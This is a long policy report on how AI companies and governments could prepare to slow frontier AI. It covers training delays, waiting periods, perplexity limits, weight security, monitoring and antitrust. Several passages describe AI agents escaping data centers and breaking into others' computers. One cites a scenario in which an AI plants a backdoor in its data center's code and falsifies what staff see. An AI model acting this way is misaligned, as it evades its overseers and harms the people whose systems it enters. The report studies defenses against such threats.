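It would be better to act on a trigger that comes before the theft. A company could decide in advance which level of security each level of capability requires, then start construction early enough to finish by the date it expects to reach that capability. Legislators could also set the deadline. Amodei's proposed law would require developers to assess security risks before they train or internally deploy a new frontier model.

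A company might also adopt some of these measures after an AI agent escapes. A model trying to copy itself out of a data center must get past many of the same barriers as a spy, and Thiergart and colleagues write that the defenses overlap substantially. After something like the July break-in, executives would probably accept tighter limits on outgoing data, but they would have less reason to pay for windowless buildings and background checks.

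## What would have to be in place before a company or government could slow AI down?

A chief executive can postpone a training run in an afternoon, whereas a secure data center takes years to build. But the order does little good unless someone has decided which work must stop, how the company will use the time, and what conditions must be met before the work resumes. A slowdown across several companies also needs legal permission and a way to catch anyone who cheats. By December 2026, the leading companies had given such orders several times but had done much less of this preparation.

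### Five kinds of slowdown

People use the word "slowdown" for measures that stop very different things.

| Form | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a release | Use of a new model by customers | Training, and use of the new model inside the company |
| Returning customers to an older model | Public use of a model already on sale | Training, and internal use of the withdrawn model |
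| Limiting internal deployment | Some or all use of a new model by staff and agents | Research with older models, and training |
| Delaying a training run | One run, and so the model it would produce | Smaller experiments and all existing models |
| A coordinated cap | Progress by any member past an agreed limit | Work below the limit, and everything that non-members do |

Withholding a release protects the public from a model whose safeguards are not ready. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But withholding a release does not reduce the danger inside the company, where the July break-in began, and the company can still use the model to build the next one.

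A company would move customers back to an older model if it found a serious fault in a new one after launch. The closest example in 2026 was probably in June, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a government order about foreign users.

Limits on internal deployment become more important as AI does more of the research, because a new model can start speeding up work on its successor as soon as its training ends. A training delay goes further, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that doesn't exist yet. But the delay may cover only one kind of training. OpenAI's two-week pause in August applied to reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

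Only a coordinated cap keeps a cautious company from falling behind the others that have joined.

### Anthropic's steps of November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident suggested that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. The essay proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with governments such as China's. It did not propose halting training.

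In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay training on its own by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to gain time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that dozens of employees had already moved to security, safeguards and alignment, and that more than 100 others were following. Amodei expects the company's smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

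Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Customers kept the models they already had, including Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier.

As the last step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend.

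These steps are small, but they do not depend on anyone else. In June, Anthropic asked for the option of a verifiable slowdown coordinated across developers and countries, according to saanyaojha in *The Capitalist's Conscience*.

Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had disclosed the training delay before November. In its October 26 prospectus, the company told investors about a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches also objects that the 14-day rule exempts safety, alignment and security research, and that Anthropic decides what qualifies.

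The exemption lets the company use its best model for safety research, and forbidding that would waste some of the time gained. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved an improvement of 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers in a similar amount of time, according to Noahpinion. But the exemption also means that the company will use the new model internally from the first day, on work that can be hard to distinguish from capabilities research.

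### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

The AI Futures Project ran these steps through its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

The number is so small because Anthropic delayed one run and carried on with its research. Its staff and existing models keep looking for better training methods, so the run should start in January with a better design than it would have had in November. The main loss is the help that the new model would have given the researchers. If that help would have made research 5 percent faster (an invented figure), going without it for 42 days costs about two days of progress:

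42 days × 0.05 = 2.1 days

The median is also only the midpoint of a wide range of possible effects. If the postponed model were the dangerous one, the delay would push back the danger by much more, perhaps by most of the six weeks. The estimate also leaves out the benefit that Amodei mainly wanted, which was to finish some of the security and alignment work before the new model existed. The delay would still provide the full six weeks for that work.

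Waiting periods do better on the group's measure because they apply to every new model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That assumes the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

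Older models keep doing research during each wait, which limits how much the waits slow a company down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but they would delay the company by less than that.

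Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, even the waiting period in his proposed law would add less than half a year. Most of the extra time would have to come from another part of the law, which would directly control the pace of frontier AI development.

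There are two main ways to write that part. The law could limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, which Lifland's group prefers. Or it could block the training and deployment of models past certain capability thresholds until safety has caught up, which Amodei prefers. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether safety has caught up. But a company that finds a more efficient training method can make a stronger model without using more chips.

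### A limit based on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki's proposal avoids that problem by measuring the model. In a post for OpenAI, Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits to perplexity, the usual measure of progress in pretraining. Developers normally report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

The table gives Pachocki's figures from tests on OpenAI's own code. A lower number means better prediction. The percentages are converted from these figures, assuming natural logarithms, and show the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gives to the correct next token.

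| Log-perplexity | Model | Probability of the correct token | Ability that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Productive use of written reasoning |
| 0.76 | A later, unnamed model | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later training mostly draws them out. Large drops in perplexity have repeatedly produced unplanned abilities. He thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, probably too fast for safety research to keep up. Developers would therefore commit not to pass a certain level of pretraining until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The limit might also slow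 the loss of readable reasoning that comes with better pretraining.

Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself. Developers test on different texts, and no competitor can run its model on OpenAI's private code. To fix this, a neutral organization could keep a secret test text and run every developer's model on it. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score, but measuring per character would fix that.

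A more serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly the same, though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of it.

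Choosing the number would also involve a lot of guesswork. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The score has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, a small improvement in the score would mean a large gain in ability, so a limit set slightly too loose could allow a much more capable model than intended.

Perplexity could still be useful as one measure among several. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, considers it a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration has come from using computing power more efficiently. OpenAI's leaders have also proposed using it together with other tests. But according to UA.News, they have not explained the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

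### What has to be ready before the order

A company can write its reasons for slowing down as if-then commitments, for example to stop if an agent escapes or a monitor fails its tests. It also has to keep checking how close its models are to any capability threshold it has set. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. If progress doubles in speed, a threshold that seemed a year away would arrive in about six months.

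Ending a slowdown takes clearer criteria than starting one, because the pressure to resume grows every week. Anthropic will resume when it is satisfied with its progress, and Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic alone decides what that means. A better rule would name a test, such as outside experts trying and failing to extract the weights, or monitors catching a set share of staged attacks. Pachocki's proposal rightly ties the next advance to a milestone, but he has not specified what a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring would have to achieve.

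Amodei used to reject slowdowns because they lacked a plan. He did not sign a 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He writes that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, so companies could have done little with the extra months. He now thinks current models provide plenty of evidence about what goes wrong.

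Using that evidence still requires a list of experiments and people who know how to run them. A hundred engineers working for six weeks put in about 600 weeks of work. But engineers from other teams will spend part of that time learning the new job, so a company gets more from a short delay if it has trained them beforehand.

Companies will be more willing to slow down if they can check that the others have. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. To check the 14-day wait, an evaluator would have to know when training ended and which model each research team used afterwards. According to thezvi, companies have so far given evaluators less access than a full employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators could address some of that concern by telling competitors only whether a company had kept its promise. OpenAI wrote in a statement that it currently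 makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Executives can order most slowdowns on their own authority, but directors have legal duties to the company and its shareholders. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists these duties among the risks of joining a pacing agreement. A board would find a slowdown easier to defend if it had approved the criteria and the likely cost in advance.

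A government would need a law that lets it slow AI down. Amodei wants officials to be able to block releases, training and internal deployment that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving them this power but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because the science of measuring these risks is immature.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, includes an emergency power to shut down AI systems. It puts a new Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement and permanently overrides state laws. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi warns that nobody could enforce the law if that official were unwilling to act or the enforcement system were not ready. Legislators can reduce that risk by funding the office and its technical staff before the power takes effect, or by leaving the states some power.

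### Antitrust clearance

A company that slows down alone has no antitrust problem, but an agreement among competitors to slow down could break the law. According to Holland & Knight, this could count as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition. An existing law that protects joint research would only partly protect such an agreement. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI faced a lawsuit over an alleged pact to slow development (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*).

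AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials were skeptical. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Current and former officials of both parties argued that existing law already permits real cooperation on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

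Antitrust law probably allows AI companies to share information about attacks and vulnerabilities, which a 2014 government statement covers for cybersecurity. But the statement does not settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them, and a joint slowdown would require such an agreement. The Justice Department has a procedure for reviewing proposed collaborations in advance, and its acting antitrust chief has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Companies could draft a narrow agreement on pace and submit it for review now, before an emergency. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid much of the difficulty, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

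### Keeping customers supplied

Most slowdowns take nothing away from customers. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today.

Withdrawing a model already on sale is harder. Customers may have built software around the model's strengths, and the replacement may fail at some of the tasks that software depends on. A company that already keeps a readable model as a fallback for its own sensitive work has done part of the preparation. To switch customers as well, it would need more computing power to run the older model and contracts that reserve the right to switch. Hospitals and other sensitive customers could test their systems on the older model once or twice a year.

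### Losing ground to rivals and to China

OpenAI said its September pause in training and testing had a "real competitive cost". Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing so, according to Tech Trenches. Neither company has published figures that would let outsiders check these losses.

Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay. On November 30, the day of the second essay, the shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45. But MSCI was adding them to its stock indexes at the close of trading, which forced index funds to buy. The shares had also fallen to $73.85 on November 25, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, and had already risen about 24 percent from that price before the essay appeared. Investors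 had known about the delay since October, so we can learn very little from the day's rise about how much it cost.

China is the most common reason for refusing a national slowdown. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins".

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States has more room to slow down than this suggests. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back their releases for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American research would shrink the lead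 but probably not eliminate it.

These are one analyst's estimates, and Chinese developers might respond by doing more original research. Release delays protect the American lead best, but they do not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies. The measures that slow this growth also give up part of the lead.

A joint slowdown would avoid this choice, but China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The US and Chinese governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed.

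### Entrenching the largest companies

Some critics think the leading developers want rules that will protect them from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to shape regulation in its favor. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people distrust the industry, UA.News reports.

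How much a slowdown entrenches the leading companies depends on its design. A waiting period or a perplexity limit that applies only to the most capable models holds them back and gives others time to catch up. Costly audits and licenses favor them if small developers have to pay too. The biggest risk to customers is a private agreement among the leaders about when to release new products, so the critics are right to want a public authority involved.

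### Pacing or halting

Those who want a full halt think Amodei's steps barely change the danger. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to about 50 when the driver needs to stop, but changed the figure to 85 after the November essay.

Lifland's group wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The American government would then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

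Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind supported his call for pacing in September. Pacing, as its supporters understand it, could still allow very fast progress. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car.

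The two sides disagree mostly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, spent well, would help greatly. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough. Nobody has strong evidence on this. Events in 2026 somewhat favor Lifland's caution, because models became harder to monitor even as companies spent much more on monitoring.

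They may also disagree about whether a pause would be good even if everyone joined. Amodei gives three reasons against one: authoritarian states might build AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first depends on whether China joins. As thezvi complains, Amodei has not said whether he would support a pause that bound every country.

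## Which measures should be prepared first?

Companies should start by keeping a recent model with readable reasoning in working order, because this costs little and gets harder with each new generation of models. Secure buildings and chips should get most of the money, since they take years to build and an emergency budget can't speed up the work much. Monitoring needs less outside help because companies already pay for it. A halt by a single company needs only a few weeks of planning.

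Slowdowns have two rows in the table because a halt by one company and a verified international agreement need very different preparation. The lead times are rough judgments.

| Measure | Likeliest trigger | Lead time without preparation | Lead time with preparation | Main cost | Who must agree | What waiting loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of all agents | An agent breaks out or does damage | About a year | Weeks | Compute and reviewers | Company leaders | Missing logs; older models that could have served as trusted monitors |
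| Readable reasoning | Damage nobody can explain, or a bad test result | 1 to 2 months to revive a saved model; 9 to 18 months to train a new one | Days to switch to a fallback; 3 to 8 weeks to retrain | A weaker or more expensive model | Company leaders; every developer, for a limit on designs | Recent readable models to fall back on |
| Security for model weights | A capability threshold or an agent's escape (a theft comes too late) | 3 years or more | Up to 6 months | Construction, slower research | Company leaders and chipmakers; legislators, for some vetting | A year of building for each year of delay |
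| Halt by one company | An alarming incident or test result | Days | Hours | Ground lost to rivals | Chief executive and board | Very little |
| Verified international slowdown | A crisis that alarms both governments | 1 to 2 years, plus negotiation | Months | Slower progress for everyone | The United States and China | Easier verification |

### Ranking the measures

The next alarm will probably come from an AI agent breaking into someone else's computers. KTVU lists five break-ins or attempts by AI agents that became public between July 21 and September 28, 2026. Companies are therefore most likely to want monitoring, but they are likely to build most of it themselves. Early work by others would add most in two areas where companies have done less, which are monitors that are weaker but more trustworthy than the models they check, and outside tests of how much any monitor misses.

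Readable reasoning comes first because a company that lets its last readable model fall out of use for a year may have nothing recent to go back to. By comparison, starting a building project a year late only delays its completion by a year. Executives might refuse to use an aging fallback, but it is still worth having because a few engineers could probably maintain it.

Weight security has the largest readiness gap. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, describes the problem as bad but among the more tractable in AI safety. Early funding does the most good on problems like this. Companies can wait to adopt the strictest working rules until models are more dangerous, but they need to start construction and order chips before then.

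The technology for verifying an international slowdown also has a long lead time, and verification gets harder while governments wait. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, points out that China is building its own chip supply chain and that the number of chips to track keeps growing. Verification still ranks below weight security because the US and China may never reach a deal, and secure weights would be useful either way.

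Preparing for a halt by one company is the lowest funding priority. The company can write its restart criteria and choose its safety experiments within weeks, so it should do this now.

### What others have put first

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *What AI companies should do*, listed what a responsible company should do even if its rivals did nothing, beginning with extreme security. A company should be able to switch this security on within about three months, with at most roughly $10 billion in upfront spending, another $10 billion a year and a 75 percent slowdown in research. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to have this ability before AI could greatly speed up AI research, perhaps as early as 2027, and advised starting with the buildings because AI would later help with much of the other security work. Monitoring for scheming models comes next on the list. Planning for a pause appears only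 in a footnote of less important or more speculative ideas, and readable reasoning is not on the list.

Less than three months later, *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave top priority to keeping AI reasoning readable. Marius Hobbhahn, who worked at Apollo Research, imagined a company that expected AI to match its best researchers by 2027 but would accept at most three months' delay. Under his plan, the company would pay up to twice as much for ordinary work, and up to five times as much for high-stakes work, if that kept the reasoning readable. Detailed monitoring would then be the main defense. The weights would need protection at SL4 or higher by the time AI could replace a top researcher. Hobbhahn thought full SL5 was probably impossible within two or three years.

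Hobbhahn noticed a weakness in this plan. A company unwilling to wait longer than three months might also refuse to pay for readable reasoning. That is roughly what happened by late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had built much of the monitoring Hobbhahn asked for, but neither had announced that it was paying extra to keep its models' reasoning readable.

In 2025, the AI Futures Project advised companies that their first priority should be to work with each other and with governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Failing that, they should plan ahead and keep governments informed. The group expected that a leading company might have only weeks to decide whether to hand its research over to an AI it did not understand. It also argued that early plans would be fairer, because no company yet knows which rules will favor it. By December 2026, Lifland, writing for the same group, wanted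 a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

All three want companies to settle their hardest decisions before they are under pressure. They differ mainly in whom they expect to act. Stein-Perlman wrote for one willing company, and Hobbhahn for a reluctant company with a passive government, while the AI Futures Project hoped to involve governments. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post thought it reasonable to assume that governments would not react in time, but also wanted a plan in case they did, with concrete proposals ready for officials who suddenly became worried. Senators did become worried in the fall of 2026, but they could not agree on a bill.

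Models that reason at length in writing were very new when Stein-Perlman wrote in October 2024, so the omission of readable reasoning is weak evidence against protecting it.

All these plans depend on assumptions that could fail. A plan that needs eight conditions to hold, each with an independent 90 percent chance, has only a 43 percent chance of working. If a company instead has three measures that each work half the time, and any one of them would prevent a disaster, at least one would work in about 88 percent of cases, as long as they fail independently. This favors spreading effort over several measures, but the four candidates are far from independent.

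### How the measures depend on one another

Monitoring and readable reasoning are the most closely linked measures. In Hobbhahn's plan, a company that loses readable reasoning has to rely mainly on control methods that assume the model is scheming and that its reasoning reveals nothing. A company that expects to lose readable reasoning should therefore already be improving monitors that judge only the model's actions. Hobbhahn also wanted experiments on whether monitors that read text miss the same cases as detectors that inspect a model's internal activity. If they do, running both adds little protection.

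AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use most of the computing power freed by a slowdown to serve customers and some of it for safety research. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the proposal would require companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company has little reason to fund capabilities research that its rivals can read. The required share for safety research would start at about 5 percent of the company's compute and rise to perhaps 25 percent if the arrangement worked.

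Without experiments ready to run, a company could not use a quarter of its compute well, and a slowdown would mostly postpone the danger.

A thief who steals a model's weights can run the copy without any of the other safety measures. So a company that invests heavily in monitoring but neglects security may end up monitoring only its own copy. Stein-Perlman adds that after a theft, American companies could not slow down by themselves and still keep their lead.

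Security also depends on monitoring. Stein-Perlman quotes a scenario in which an AI that writes code for its own data center adds a backdoor, takes over the machines, and then alters what staff see on their screens. A monitor that checked the code might prevent this, but physical barriers would not.

A slowdown is more likely to give a company enough time to set up a missing monitor than to construct a missing building. Six weeks may be enough to extend a monitor that already works elsewhere in the company, but it is only about 4 percent of the time needed for a three-year construction project.

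### Changing one assumption at a time

If the window lasts only two weeks, a company could use little beyond the measures that are ready to switch on. It could close accounts, stop training runs, extend its existing monitors and move sensitive work to a fallback model. It could not bring in the full security rules, even with the buildings finished, because introducing them could take up to six months. Rehearsals and upkeep of the fallback model would therefore matter more than construction.

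If the window lasted a year, a company could build much of its monitoring from scratch, so preparing it in advance would add less. The company could also finish a secure site that was already two thirds complete. Early work on buildings and verification would gain the most value.

The next assumption is about who takes part. Suppose only one company is willing to act, and it accepts Stein-Perlman's maximum slowdown of 75 percent while its rivals continue at full speed. It falls behind by nine months for every year it works this way:

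time until rivals catch up = lead ÷ 0.75

Under such strict security, a six-month lead would last eight months and a three-month lead would last four. To keep its lead, one company can therefore use such security only around the most dangerous stage, so it is important to have everything built by then. Monitoring and a fallback model would use up the lead much more slowly.

A binding law would make limits on model designs and longer slowdowns realistic, so training auditors and drafting rules would become higher priorities. How much preparation these measures need depends on the law. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a pause in frontier training with almost no preparation, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Another option would bar companies from using any model less than about nine months old for AI research, and auditors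 would have to learn to recognize such use. The group's most ambitious option would cap the existential risk each company poses at a level such as 1 percent a month. That would require expert assessors whose estimates the government trusted, and the group warns that officials could carry it out badly or abuse it.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, states that the kind of pacing its authors prefer will be impossible without preparation now. This seems to contradict the AI Futures Project, but the institute wants to move resources away from only the riskiest research, and that is harder to administer than a general pause.

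A law can also produce paperwork without improving safety much. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy of its own. It would be more useful for legislators to prepare specific tests than another reporting form.

If AI speeds up research sharply, it will shorten software work much more than construction. That strengthens the case for starting construction now, unless the acceleration comes before the buildings can be ready. In that case, a company would do better to aim for SL4, as Hobbhahn suggested, and slow down to protect its later models. Its fallback model would also become outdated within months.

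Waiting periods have more effect when AI does more of the research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. They estimated that if developers had to wait 14 days before using each new model to help with research, superintelligence would arrive 37 days later. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days.

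If monitors stop working, most of the money spent on extending them is wasted. The readable fallback model then becomes the most valuable preparation, because staff could still follow what it was doing and halting newer models may be the only safe choice. Hobbhahn wanted any company that could no longer understand its model's reasoning to say so publicly as soon as possible.

No measure ranks first in all these cases. Construction stops being the priority if windows are very short or AI research accelerates too soon, and the fallback loses most of its value if models improve very fast. Since nobody knows which assumption will hold, it makes sense to fund both measures.

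### Who should prepare what

A small research group can do work that needs nobody's permission and that companies have little reason to do. It can test whether different monitors miss the same cases, try retraining methods on open-weight models, and compare the readability of models from different developers. It can also prepare work for a slowdown. Hobbhahn suggested that researchers might write a hundred project proposals for AI systems to carry out later, which a company with spare compute could start on within days.

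Only a company can keep complete logs of its agents, maintain a fallback model, train its reviewers and build its own secure sites. It also has to choose who makes the difficult decisions. The AI Futures Project recommends at least appointing a safety officer whom executives must consult before a risky deployment, because shareholders and the chief executive will have strong financial reasons not to pause.

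Some of the companies' documents should already exist. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers are supposed to arrange outside evaluations, forecast when their models will reach the next level of risk, and explain how they protect the models' weights. The AI Futures Project points out that the US government could request these documents in an emergency. They might contain little about the most dangerous models, though, because the code does not require reports on models that a company uses only internally.

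Governments have to prepare the measures that no company can adopt alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Marsh proposes two such tools: a registry of AI chips, and equipment that would let a data center serve customers but not train models. Installing and checking the equipment would take a few thousand vetted people. Without that workforce in place, a government could not quickly enforce an agreement.

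In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend 23 steps that they expect to be useful even if a slowdown proves unnecessary. According to the Institute for Progress, one of these steps is to use the existing talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

Diplomats can draft an agreement early. Chatham House, a British policy institute, gives the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment to phase down HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases. American officials had a full draft years before countries agreed on the amendment, and the draft sped up the final agreement. Chatham House also recommends emergency powers over AI that take effect under conditions set in advance and remain subject to the courts.

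*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) advises governments to build capacity now and avoid heavy regulation in the short term. This works well for inspectors, chip registries and draft laws, which a government can keep ready at modest cost. It works less well for keeping models' reasoning readable, because by the time officials decide to regulate model designs, developers may have trained several generations of models that can do much of their reasoning without writing it down. Governments could make a small exception now by requiring developers to report how much computing each model can do between pieces of readable text.
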